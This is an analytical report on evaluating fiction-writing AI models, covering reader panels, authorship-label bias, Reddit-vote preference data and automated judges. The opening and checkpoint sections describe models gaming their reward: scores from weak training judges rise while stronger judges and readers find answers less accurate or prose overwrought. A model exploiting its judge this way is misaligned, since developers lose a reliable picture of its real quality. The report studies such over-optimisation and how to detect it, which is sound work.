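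Judges with rubrics can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions and checked them with three stronger judges. When the weak GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the points the model had newly earned, and by the end they rejected 65%. A better training judge prevented this increase.

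Even with the better training judge, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A human panel that scored answers with the training rubric could easily make the same mistake.

### What over-optimised fiction looks like

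In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on Reddit writing prompts. The model was rewarded when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred its story to a person's story for the same prompt. More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other training method in the study.

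A second judge, GPT-5.5 with a different prompt, did not expose the problem and gave these stories the highest win rate in the study. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because there is nothing wrong with one ominous story, and the fault only becomes obvious after reading a dozen. A panel whose members each read one or two stories could miss it for the same reason, so it would be sensible to have a few people read many stories from one model, even though they will learn to recognise that model.

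As a remedy, the researchers trained a second model to distinguish summaries of human stories from summaries of AI ones, and rewarded the writing model for fooling it. This kept most of the improvement in win rate, which rose from 2% to 22% against human stories, and the range of styles stayed much closer to the human one. GPT-5.5 produced all of these measurements, so it is unknown whether readers would prefer the more varied stories.

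In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write very long texts, with separate rewards for length, quality and format. In the most successful version, its Elo rating rose to about 1,400. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers had also used to build their quality reward model, so the judge and the reward model may well have shared biases.

Rajendhran and colleagues later gave the finished model prompts for stories of specified lengths. When a prompt requested 2,000 to 3,000 words, the typical story ran to about 11,000. Across all the prompts, 58% of the lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier lines, although the format reward had penalised repetition. Any reader would have noticed the copying within a few pages. Over-optimisation is at most part of the explanation for the repetition, because the prompts were unlike those the model was trained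 on and it repeated itself much less on two other benchmarks.

### How POLARIS earned its reward

POLARIS-9B is a particularly useful case because its developers published the reward, scores from several judges and readers' opinions. Rajendhran and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B and trained it on 1,388 prompts derived from stories in 100 published anthologies. Gemini 3 Flash scored each new story on the rubric of merits and faults, for a maximum of 108 points. The reward was approximately

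(g × score/108 − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length error − blank) × length factor

The last penalty applies to nearly empty outputs. The factor g falls to zero for badly malformed stories, so a high score cannot make up for the malformed text. The judge tends to score short stories too high because they have fewer sentences in which it can find faults. The length factor corrects for this by reducing their reward, which is multiplied by about 0.71 for a story of half the target length.

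Each group of five new stories also included the human-written story the prompt was based on, which the judge scored the same way. The human story usually scored higher than the model's attempts, so training also moved the model towards it.

None of this fully solved the problem of purple prose, which had led the researchers to add overwrought language to the list of faults. The training judge's scores for that fault improved less than most. Scores from GPT-5.4, which had no part in the training, show the same thing on a separate rubric with 20 points for each quality or fault:

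| Quality or fault | Qwen3.5-9B | POLARIS-9B | GPT-5.4's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (higher is better) | 7.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Weak dialogue (lower is better) | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative (lower is better) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Purple prose (lower is better) | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor (lower is better) | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

Training halved the scores for weak dialogue and predictability but barely changed the score for ornament. POLARIS-9B's total on that rubric rose from 42.6 to 59.8, but the total alone doesn't show this difference.

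### What the readers thought

Rajendhran and colleagues hired two readers to rate 60 pieces of writing, one by each of three models for each of 20 prompts. The readers did not know which model had written which piece. With two readers and 20 prompts, there are 40 comparisons for each pair of models.

| Pairing | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate for POLARIS-9B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
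| POLARIS-9B and Qwen3.5-9B | 23 | 9 | 8 | 67.5% | 55.0% to 80.0% |
| POLARIS-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 14 | 13 | 13 | 51.2% | 41.2% to 61.2% |

The first result is good evidence that training improved the model, but the second is much less informative. The researchers describe the two models as at parity, but the interval is consistent with a preference of about 60% in either direction. Reliably detecting a 60% preference would take about 230 comparisons, with two readers per pair and the panel-planning assumptions used earlier.

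Some of the pieces were not fiction. Twelve of the 20 prompts came from LongBench-Write, a general writing benchmark, including requests for a wedding speech and for the background section of a study of supermarket software. Wins on prompts like these count toward the win rates but are not evidence of better stories.

The readers' comments revealed more than the win rates. Readers praised the model's atmosphere and distinctive voice but repeatedly complained of heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details. In one story, a reformed hacker on a first date sees everything as a computer system. One reader liked it but thought it "gets buried under a bit too much jargon" and was logically incoherent. Another story turned washing dishes into an Arthurian quest. One reader gave it a 5, while the other gave it a 2 and wrote, "The metaphors did not often match the action."

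These complaints match GPT-5.4's low marks for purple prose, so at least one judge could detect the fault. But purple prose has little weight in the total score.

The readers tended to rate POLARIS-9B higher for voice and the 27B model higher for coherence and prose craft. GPT-5.4, the automated judge, scored the two models about equally for coherence on requests of up to 4,000 words. The disagreement about coherence is tentative and needs a larger study, because the readers saw stories from only 20 prompts and the judge scored stories from different ones.

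### The judges' larger lead

The training judge put POLARIS-9B further ahead than the readers did. In Gemini 3 Flash's pairwise ranking on 45 prompts from the anthologies, POLARIS-9B had an Elo rating of 1419 and Qwen3.5-27B had 1285. That 134-point lead implies a win rate of about 68%, which is above the readers' interval. The table compares the readers' win rates with those implied by the judges' Elo ratings. The last two columns use the same stories, written for 32 creative-writing prompts.

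| POLARIS-9B against | Readers | Gemini 3 Flash, anthology prompts | Gemini 3 Flash, creative-writing prompts | Claude Sonnet 5, creative-writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.5% | 87% | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.2% | 68% | 70% | 61% |

This pattern suggests over-optimisation but does not prove it. The judge compared stories side by side on one quality at a time, whereas the readers gave each piece an overall rating. The anthology prompts resembled the training prompts, and the ranking on them also counted how closely each story matched the requested length.

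Inconsistency in the readers' ratings could also explain much of the difference. The reliability of their average was 0.54, which implies about 0.37 for one reader. If the readers' underlying tastes matched the judge's verdicts exactly and the ratings followed a bell curve, noise of this size would reduce a win rate of 87% to about 75% and one of 68% to about 61%. The 75% is well inside the readers' interval for the first win rate, and the 61% is at the edge of their interval for the second. This calculation probably exaggerates the noise, because the reliability figure counts a reader's general harshness as disagreement, and harshness cancels out when the same person rates both stories.

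The other judges' scores are better evidence that Gemini 3 Flash overrated POLARIS-9B, which was trained on its scores. Gemini 3 Flash put POLARIS-9B 149 Elo points ahead of the 27B model, while Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same stories, put it 79 points ahead. Using the rubric for the same creative-writing benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored POLARIS-9B only slightly higher than the 27B model, 70.3 to 68.9. On the anthology prompts, however, GPT-5.4 used the rubric from training and gave POLARIS-9B a clear lead, 52.1 to 42.8.

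The researchers conclude that self-preference did not produce the ranking, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS-9B. This is a fair point, but over-optimisation could still have produced POLARIS-9B's high ranking.

Comparing automated scores with human ratings piece by piece would be more informative than these averages. Among the published examples from the creative-writing benchmark, the two with the highest automated scores, 78 and 76, each got a 3 from both readers. Three others scored about 65 and got average ratings of 4, 3.5 and 3. The researchers chose these five as illustrations, so they prove nothing, but the full study has automated scores and two human ratings for all 60 pieces, which would be easy to correlate.

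### How independent the check was

The readers were outsiders, but the researchers controlled the rest of the study. They recruited four freelancers through Upwork and kept two, based on how they did on practice pieces and the quality of their written feedback. This probably selected careful readers, but it may also have favoured people with tastes similar to the researchers'. The researchers sampled the prompts randomly, which was a good safeguard against choosing flattering ones.

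The researchers also wrote the readers' rubric. It differed from the training rubric, but the two shared several qualities, including voice, coherence and fulfilment of the prompt. Scoring these qualities just before or after giving an overall rating may lead readers to give them more weight in that rating. It is unclear from the study's description whether the readers knew what the training had rewarded. Their complaints about overloaded prose suggest that they were not trying to please anyone.

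### A reward model trained on screenwriters' choices

Another approach is to make the judge agree better with people before training on its scores. *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper from Alibaba, started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one. The screenwriters had not explained their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that chose the same story as the screenwriter whichever story came first, and trained a reward model to imitate them.

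They then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs where several commercial models had agreed. The finished reward model writes an analysis of two stories before choosing one.

On 500 new pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. The 68.3% is hard to judge without knowing how often two screenwriters agree with each other. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the lead over Claude is probably real.

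A judge that disagrees with experts on nearly a third of pairs can still be useful for training if its mistakes are mostly noise, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons and leave the model improving roughly as intended. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a bias toward ornate dialogue, training will amplify them. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so people can tell them apart only by reading the trained model's stories.

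The researchers had people read continuations that the trained model wrote for 300 new prompts, each with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. The model's win rate was 77% against the version before this training, 73% against a version trained on the conventional reward model, and 67% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The most useful comparison changed only the reward model used in training. People preferred stories from the model trained with the better reward model, with a win rate of 62.7%. This is direct evidence that improving a judge's agreement with people can improve a trained model's stories. It also makes it less likely that the gains came only from quirks of the new reward model.

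This panel may have been larger than the one for POLARIS-9B, but it is harder to assess because the paper does not state who the annotators were, who recruited them or what they knew about the models. If they were the company's own screenwriters, they may have had the same tastes as those whose choices had trained the reward model. The result would then be a fair test of whether the model pleases the company's screenwriters, but a weaker test of whether it pleases other people.

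### The closest thing to an outside panel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, recruited readers through Prolific who worked in creative writing. Their model learned to plan the next chapter of a novel, and the reward depended on how much the plan helped an untrained model predict the real chapter:

improvement = 1 − (perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

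For example, a plan that reduced the chapter's perplexity from 20 to 19.6, a 2% improvement, would earn the full reward. The reward used no automated judge and never scored the model's own prose, so the model could not have increased its reward by writing more ornately.

Readers preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans an estimated 76.5% of the time over chapters written without a plan, and 64.7% of the time over chapters written from an untrained model's plans. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of training. With 20 pairs per comparison, a result of 65% has an interval of about 41% to 85%, so training may have made little difference. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between the reward and readers' choices was 0.33, which is weak but statistically significant.

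These readers came from outside the laboratory, but the researchers chose the books and wrote the questions. None of these projects had an independent panel, unaware of the training aim, rate a fiction model trained on automated rewards. Such a study may exist, perhaps in a company's release notes, but it is hard to find among research preprints.

### Reading the versions in between

Finding out whether training went on too long requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. Comparing only the finished model with its starting point cannot show this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring checkpoints every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the model has learned to exploit the training judge. According to the paper, a judge with a fixed bias,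 such as one that always adds five points, cannot produce this pattern.

The argument holds for a constant bias, but many biases are not constant. If the stronger judge also overrates ornate prose, its score may keep rising as the prose becomes more ornate, in which case the two curves will never separate. The main reason to have people read checkpoints too is that they could expose a bias the judges share.

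There seems to be no published study in which people have done this for fiction. Rajendhran and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge, to track POLARIS-9B on 100 prompts kept out of training. The model's score was still rising when they stopped training to save money. They take this as a sign that further training might have helped, but the training judge's score would probably have kept rising whether or not it did. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge did best on a separate test at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain on that test, while the training judge's score was at or near its highest.

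Cost is an obstacle. At the rates and reading times used earlier, comparing four checkpoints with the starting model would cost about $10,900, assuming ten readers per pair and a study large enough to detect a 60% preference in each comparison. Training POLARIS-9B cost less than $500. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would cost far more, because the differences between them are smaller.

A cheaper plan is to have people compare only the final model with a checkpoint from the middle of training. A method from Mahmoud and colleagues could help choose that checkpoint. They had each checkpoint write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability the same checkpoint assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' score was highest, and it required no outside judge.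 Nobody appears to have tried it on fiction, but if it fails there, the only harm is a worse choice of checkpoint. If readers prefer the middle checkpoint while the judge prefers the final model, the developer should release the middle checkpoint.

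## Blind experiments with different kinds of readers

A claim that "readers prefer" a model's stories is incomplete unless it specifies which readers and what they knew about who wrote the stories. In one experiment, trained writers and lay readers judged the same pairs of texts and disagreed about whether the human or the AI writing was better. In others, people rated the same story differently depending on who it was labeled as written by.

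### Trained writers and lay readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should cover. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 short excerpts.

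The AI excerpts came from two conditions. In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 of the authors, all living.

Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt on the same content. For the quality question, they chose the better-written one. For the fidelity question, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style and voice. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay readers were 131 college graduates from Prolific.

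Chakrabarty and Dhillon's January 2026 paper reports the same experiment as the October 2025 paper. Both describe 28 writers, 131 lay readers and the same 50 authors, under the same ethics approval number. The number of judgements also matches. Three experts and five lay readers answering two questions about each of 240 pairs should give 3,840 judgements, the total in the October paper. The January paper adds an analysis of the readers' reasons and interviews with 21 of the writers. A later revision of the October paper enlarged the lay group to 516 but kept the same 28 experts. A review that treated all three versions as separate studies would therefore count the experts three times.

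The odds ratios in the October paper are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p). The researchers divided these by the odds of choosing the human excerpt, (1 − p)/p, so

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, not the 12% you would get by treating the ratio as ordinary odds. The table shows win rates for the AI excerpts, converted from the original ratios in brackets.

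| AI condition | Question | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Quality | 27% (0.13) | 55% (1.55) |
| Prompting | Fidelity | 29% (0.16) | 48% (0.86) |
| Fine-tuning | Quality | 58% (1.87) | 61% (2.42) |
| Fine-tuning | Fidelity | 74% (8.16) | 74% (8.29) |

The researchers describe the experts' preference for human writing in the prompting condition as six- to eightfold, but the actual odds were between 2.5 and 3 to 1. They also put the lay readers' win rate for prompted quality at 61%, which seems to come from treating 1.55 as ordinary odds. The January paper supports a lower figure, since lay readers favoured the AI excerpt in 56% of pairs when each pair is counted as a win for the excerpt most of its readers chose.

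Majority voting makes preferences look stronger. On prompted quality, experts chose the human excerpt in about 73% of individual judgements, but the majority chose it in 82.7% of pairs. A reader comparing studies needs to know which figure each paper reports.

The experts' change of mind about quality after fine-tuning is less certain than the published interval suggests. The interval allows for the habits of individual readers, but apparently not for several people judging each pair. Experts agreed closely about these pairs (kappa of 0.67), so after a correction for the design effect, the 58% for quality has a margin of about nine points either way and could be due to chance. Even that margin may be too narrow, because each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, which appeared in three pairs. The experts' 74% for fidelity is well outside the range expected by chance.

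The larger lay group liked the fine-tuned excerpts even more than the first group did. Its odds ratio for quality was 5.42, or a win rate of about 70%, compared with 61% for the first group, whose interval reached only 65%. Both groups were recruited from Prolific under similar rules and judged the same 90 pairs. Lay panels evidently vary by more than their published margins of error, as Karpinska and colleagues found with Mechanical Turk.

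All three AI models are now old, so none of these win rates is a good estimate for current models. The gap between the two groups on prompted quality (27% versus 55%) is the more lasting result because both groups read the same texts.

### Why the groups disagreed

In their written reasons, lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was clear or easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying what made them so. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay readers, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image suited the theme.

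Experts and lay readers sometimes noticed the same feature and drew opposite conclusions. One excerpt followed a self-deprecating character in a voice full of internet slang. An expert preferred it because the slang made the character believable. A lay reader preferred the other excerpt because the one with slang was "hard to grasp at first" and needed rereading. Another lay reader complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, although Wallace is famous for them.

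The groups differed in more than training. The experts had spent hours writing imitations for the same project, so they knew the task well and had probably studied some of the authors. They were also judging their peers' work, and a taste for the kind of prose that writing programmes teach could have inclined them towards the human excerpts. Professional critics with no connection to those programmes might have favoured those excerpts less.

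In interviews a few weeks after the judging, the researchers revealed which excerpts were by AI. Some experts then doubted their own criteria. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more unusual. It is hard to know whether this was an accurate memory or a way to explain an uncomfortable discovery, so it is better to collect readers' reasons before telling them who wrote what.

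### What a label does

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested the effect of authorship labels in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). They gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that the story was by a person or by AI, but the label was sometimes false. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

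Readers rated the AI stories higher on both measures. They also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whether or not a person had written them. AI stories that readers believed were by people received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

The evidence about labels is much stronger than the evidence about AI writing. The label varied while the story stayed the same, so one unusually good story could not produce the difference. But the comparison of human and AI writing depends on which stories the researchers chose, and there were only three of each. Suppose the ratings of two people who read the same story correlate at 0.1. With about 280 readers per story, the design effect is 29, so the 1,682 readers give about as much information as 58 people who each read a different story. A difference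 between human and AI writing would then have to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, whereas an analysis that ignored the correlation would count a difference of 0.1 standard deviations as significant.

An experiment with more stories had a different result. It used 200 stories, written by 100 students and by ChatGPT from similar prompts, and 380 people each read one without knowing its source. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but the AI stories drew them into the story world less. Its human authors were amateurs and its prompts were different, so it does not refute the Villanova result, but it shows the risk of generalising from six stories.

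Other researchers have found the same penalty for an AI label. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated identical texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written. The researchers tried to reduce the penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that "nothing reliably reduced the bias". The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed as more people have started using AI.

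The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that readers gave lower ratings to stories they believed were by AI, even when a person had written them.

### Labels and automated judges

Automated judges can be more sensitive than people to labels that say whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models compared the two versions and chose the one they thought better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels and some saw the labels reversed. The table shows how often the people and the models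 chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column overstates the effect of telling a panel who wrote each version. People who saw true labels chose GPT-4's version 7.5 points less often than people who saw no labels. That drop is still as large as many plausible gains from a round of training, and it turned a small but significant preference for the AI version into no clear preference.

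The labels affected all 13 models more than they affected the people. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by each of the 14, and reversing the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points. A dislike of GPT-4's writing in particular therefore cannot explain the result.

The models also changed their standards to suit the label. For the Cockney version, Wright spelled the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly used slang. With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials and criticised it as ordinary English with occasional slang. With the labels reversed, they chose the same version in 35 of 39 and praised it as natural. So a judge's explanation can sound reasonable and still be a poor guide to why it made its choice.

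People may be better at resisting a label when a rule is easy to check. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% with reversed ones. People chose it 39% of the time with true labels and 18% with reversed ones. Only about 30 people judged it in each condition, so the drop could be chance.

Some of the effect on people may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels and found similar effects, but only with models as judges. The models also had to explain their choices and the people did not, which might have affected how much each focused on the labels. Readers were matching texts to styles, so the 13.7 points may not apply to how much people enjoy a story.

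Labels that identify stories as AI-written are a serious problem when a panel compares AI stories with human ones. They matter less when readers compare a model's stories from before and after training, since both are by AI and any penalty for the label should mostly cancel out. The labels might still make readers look harder for signs of AI and give a lower rating to whichever version has more of them.

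### Readers who can recognise AI writing

In two further experiments at Villanova, 905 adults read a human story and an AI story and guessed the source of each. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

Other readers are much better at telling AI text from human text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time, across 16 datasets in nine languages. The study was designed to find the upper limit of human accuracy and covered many kinds of writing, so ordinary fiction readers would probably do worse. The annotators did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they were unsure of its source.

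Recruiting experts in fiction is therefore different from recruiting experienced AI users. A frequent AI user with no literary training may recognise a model's writing within a paragraph, while a novelist who never uses a chatbot may not be able to tell that a model wrote the story. After readers finish rating, researchers should ask them how often they use AI and check whether frequent users rated the stories differently.

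### Two profiles of readers

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that differences between readers explain much of the conflict among earlier studies. They combined five datasets, totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, vocabulary, how varied the topics were and how much the emotional tone changed.

For each reader, the researchers took every pair of stories that the reader had scored differently and calculated the difference on each feature. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which story the reader had preferred. The forest also gives each feature an importance, based on how much it helped the trees separate preferred stories from the rest. The researchers then grouped readers whose feature importances were similar.

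The readers fell into two groups. For the first, mostly lay readers, the important features were sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. For the second, mostly critics and professional writers, they were variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. The forests had no information about the readers' training, so the match between the groups and expertise is striking.

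The trouble is that different readers had read different stories. These are four of the five datasets, with the share of preferences that went to AI texts:

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | Preferences for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | 61 synopses by average writers | 61 by a small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | 5 stories | 60 by 12 models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | 60 synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 120 by GPT-4 | 13.1% |
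| 7 critics and writers | 12 stories from *The New Yorker* | 36 by three models | 2.2% |

Further down the table, the readers are more expert and the human authors are more accomplished, so the fall from 57.6% to 2.2% could be due to the readers, the stories or both. Business students might have preferred stories from *The New Yorker* to GPT-3.5's as strongly as the critics did, but none of these studies tested that.

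The two profiles have the same problem. Pron's synopses differed from GPT-4's on several features, and the experts usually preferred Pron's. Any feature that separated the two authors would therefore help a forest predict the experts' choices, whether or not the experts cared about it. The groups may also partly reflect which dataset a reader came from, and business students from a single study make up two-thirds of the readers.

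The literature students are some evidence against this explanation, because they all rated stories from the same collection and still fell into both groups. But there were only ten students, and each rated about 13 stories, so their individual profiles must be very uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that their data are observational and cannot show what caused the readers' preferences. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence for it.

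### Taste and error

Readers may disagree about a story because their tastes differ, because they read carelessly, or because they missed something they would have cared about. Researchers will mistake random clicks for preferences if they attribute all disagreement to taste, and they will discard real differences between audiences if they treat it all as error.

The results for prompted AI excerpts allow a partial test. Suppose lay readers had the same tastes as the experts but chose at random some of the time. If q is the share of random choices, their win rate for AI quality would be

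0.27 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q

Random error can never lead readers to choose the AI excerpts more than 50% of the time, however careless they are. Lay readers chose them 55% of the time, and the larger lay group also favoured them, so random error alone cannot explain the disagreement about quality.

Hurried reading could still have systematically affected the lay readers' preferences. Smooth, simple prose is easier to enjoy at speed, and readers paid by the task have a reason to hurry. The same readers might have preferred the more demanding excerpts if they had taken longer. An experiment could test this by having some lay readers read slowly and answer questions about the text, then checking whether their preferences moved towards the experts'.

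Fidelity to an author's style is a different kind of question, because readers can compare an excerpt with a real passage. Lay readers' 48% is close to chance, while experts clearly thought the prompted models had missed the style. Carelessness could explain this result only if it accounted for about 90% of the lay choices. That seems unlikely, since lay readers favoured the fine-tuned excerpts on fidelity exactly as strongly as the experts did. Lay readers probably recognised close imitations but missed some of the flaws in weaker ones, so it would be misleading to call this a difference in taste.

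Disagreement within each group is harder to interpret. Among the 131 lay readers, kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 among the experts. Low agreement could mean that lay readers have many different tastes, or that their choices are mostly noise. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two. Suppose each rating is a sum of three parts:

rating = shared opinion + personal taste + momentary error

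If the shared, taste and error parts of a rating are unrelated, the expected correlation between two different readers is V(shared) / V(total). The correlation between one reader's first and second ratings of the same stories is (V(shared) + V(taste)) / V(total). Subtracting the first correlation from the second gives the share of variation due to personal taste. For example, if different readers correlate at 0.1 and readers correlate with themselves at 0.5, taste accounts for 40% of the variation and error for 50%. The second reading should come some weeks later, so that readers do not rely on memory of their first answers.

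Chakrabarty and colleagues don't describe asking readers to judge the same story twice. Adding repeat judgements to a panel would take little extra work, since a few dozen readers could each reread five or six stories.

The experts' high agreement does not prove that they were right, because people who have attended similar programmes may share a taste as well as a skill. In some cases, however, two experts independently objected to the same fault, such as over-explanation in an imitation of Annie Ernaux. A developer can check such a complaint against the text and decide whether to act on it.

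### Reporting each group separately

Averaging the judgments of experts and lay readers can produce a result that depends mainly on how many of each the researchers hired. With three experts and five lay readers per pair, the combined win rate for prompted AI on quality is about 45%, a modest preference for human writing. With 19 lay readers per pair, as in the enlarged study, and the same preferences in each group, it would be about 52%, a slight preference for the AI writing.

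Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results separately for experts and lay readers, but they combine the two groups when comparing results for individual authors. In the combined results, fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 23 of 30 authors. Most of those judgements came from lay readers, so the figure is weak evidence of for how many authors experts alone would have preferred the models.

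A panel's report should therefore describe its readers precisely, for example as "college graduates from Prolific, born in Britain or the United States" rather than "human readers". These people may differ from regular buyers of literary fiction, and from the fantasy fans who might take part in a public vote like the one the novelist Mark Lawrence organised. A developer that needs a single number should decide how much weight to give each group of readers before seeing the results, based on whom the model is for, and publish the separate figures as well.

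The automated judge also needs to be compared with each group separately, because the judges in the experiment with five-sentence stories agreed with lay readers but not with experts.

Showing that two groups disagree takes more data than measuring one group's preference. If experts are indifferent and lay readers choose the trained model 60% of the time, a study needs about 385 independent comparisons from each group to detect the difference reliably, about twice as many as for the lay preference alone. If three experts read each pair and agreed as much as they did on the prompted excerpts, the experts' total would rise to about 700 readings, which would cost about $5,300 at the $75 the researchers paid for ten quality comparisons. Researchers who can't afford this can still report both groups' results, but they shouldn't conclude that the groups agree just because the difference was not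 significant.

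## Votes gathered outside the laboratory

Public votes cost much less than a panel because readers vote for free. They vote on stories on Reddit, on websites that compare chatbots and on novelists' blogs, often in far greater numbers than a research budget could pay for. Researchers who use these votes cannot control who takes part, what order they read the stories in or whether they finish them.

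### How Reddit votes become preference data

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a forum with more than a million stories. Readers can upvote any story with one click, but upvote counts alone are a poor measure of quality, because stories posted early have more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to get more of them.

The researchers first removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). They then paired the remaining stories and kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser and led by at least 25% of its own upvotes. If one story had 400 upvotes and another, posted three hours later, had 200, they would drop the pair, because the earlier story may have won only by having more time to collect upvotes. They would keep the pair if the counts were reversed.

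In 65% of the pairs that passed these tests, the longer story won, so a judge could have matched that share of the votes by always choosing the longer story. To remove this shortcut, the researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This meant discarding at least 305 of every 1,000 pairs.

This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The judges were less likely to have already seen the newer stories in training.

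The corrections seem to have been worth the lost data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the posting-time rule did not exceed about 65% on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction, levelled off at about 70% and was strongly biased toward longer stories. But the comparison somewhat favours the corrected data, because the test pairs went through the same filters.

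Fein and colleagues mention that social dynamics, humour and an author's existing reputation also influence the votes. They read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. One prompt, for example, asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. A statistical analysis suggested that the forum's voters liked introspection, dark wit and warm families, and disliked long passages of world-building. Editors of a literary magazine might well have different preferences.

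### Judges and reward models on Reddit stories

The table shows how often several judges and reward models picked the story with more upvotes.

| Judge or reward model | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Reward model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| Reward model that only names the better story | 78% |
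| Reward model that gives each story a score | 78% |

With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error is under two percentage points, so the best reward models' lead over Claude is probably real. That lead is unsurprising, because those models were trained on tens of thousands of this forum's votes and Claude was not. All the prompted judges date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

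The researchers helped the prompted judges by writing six prompts and keeping the most accurate one for each model family. In three of the six, they asked which story would get more upvotes, which is a different question from which story is better. A judge that gets better at predicting Reddit votes is not necessarily more useful to a developer who wants good fiction.

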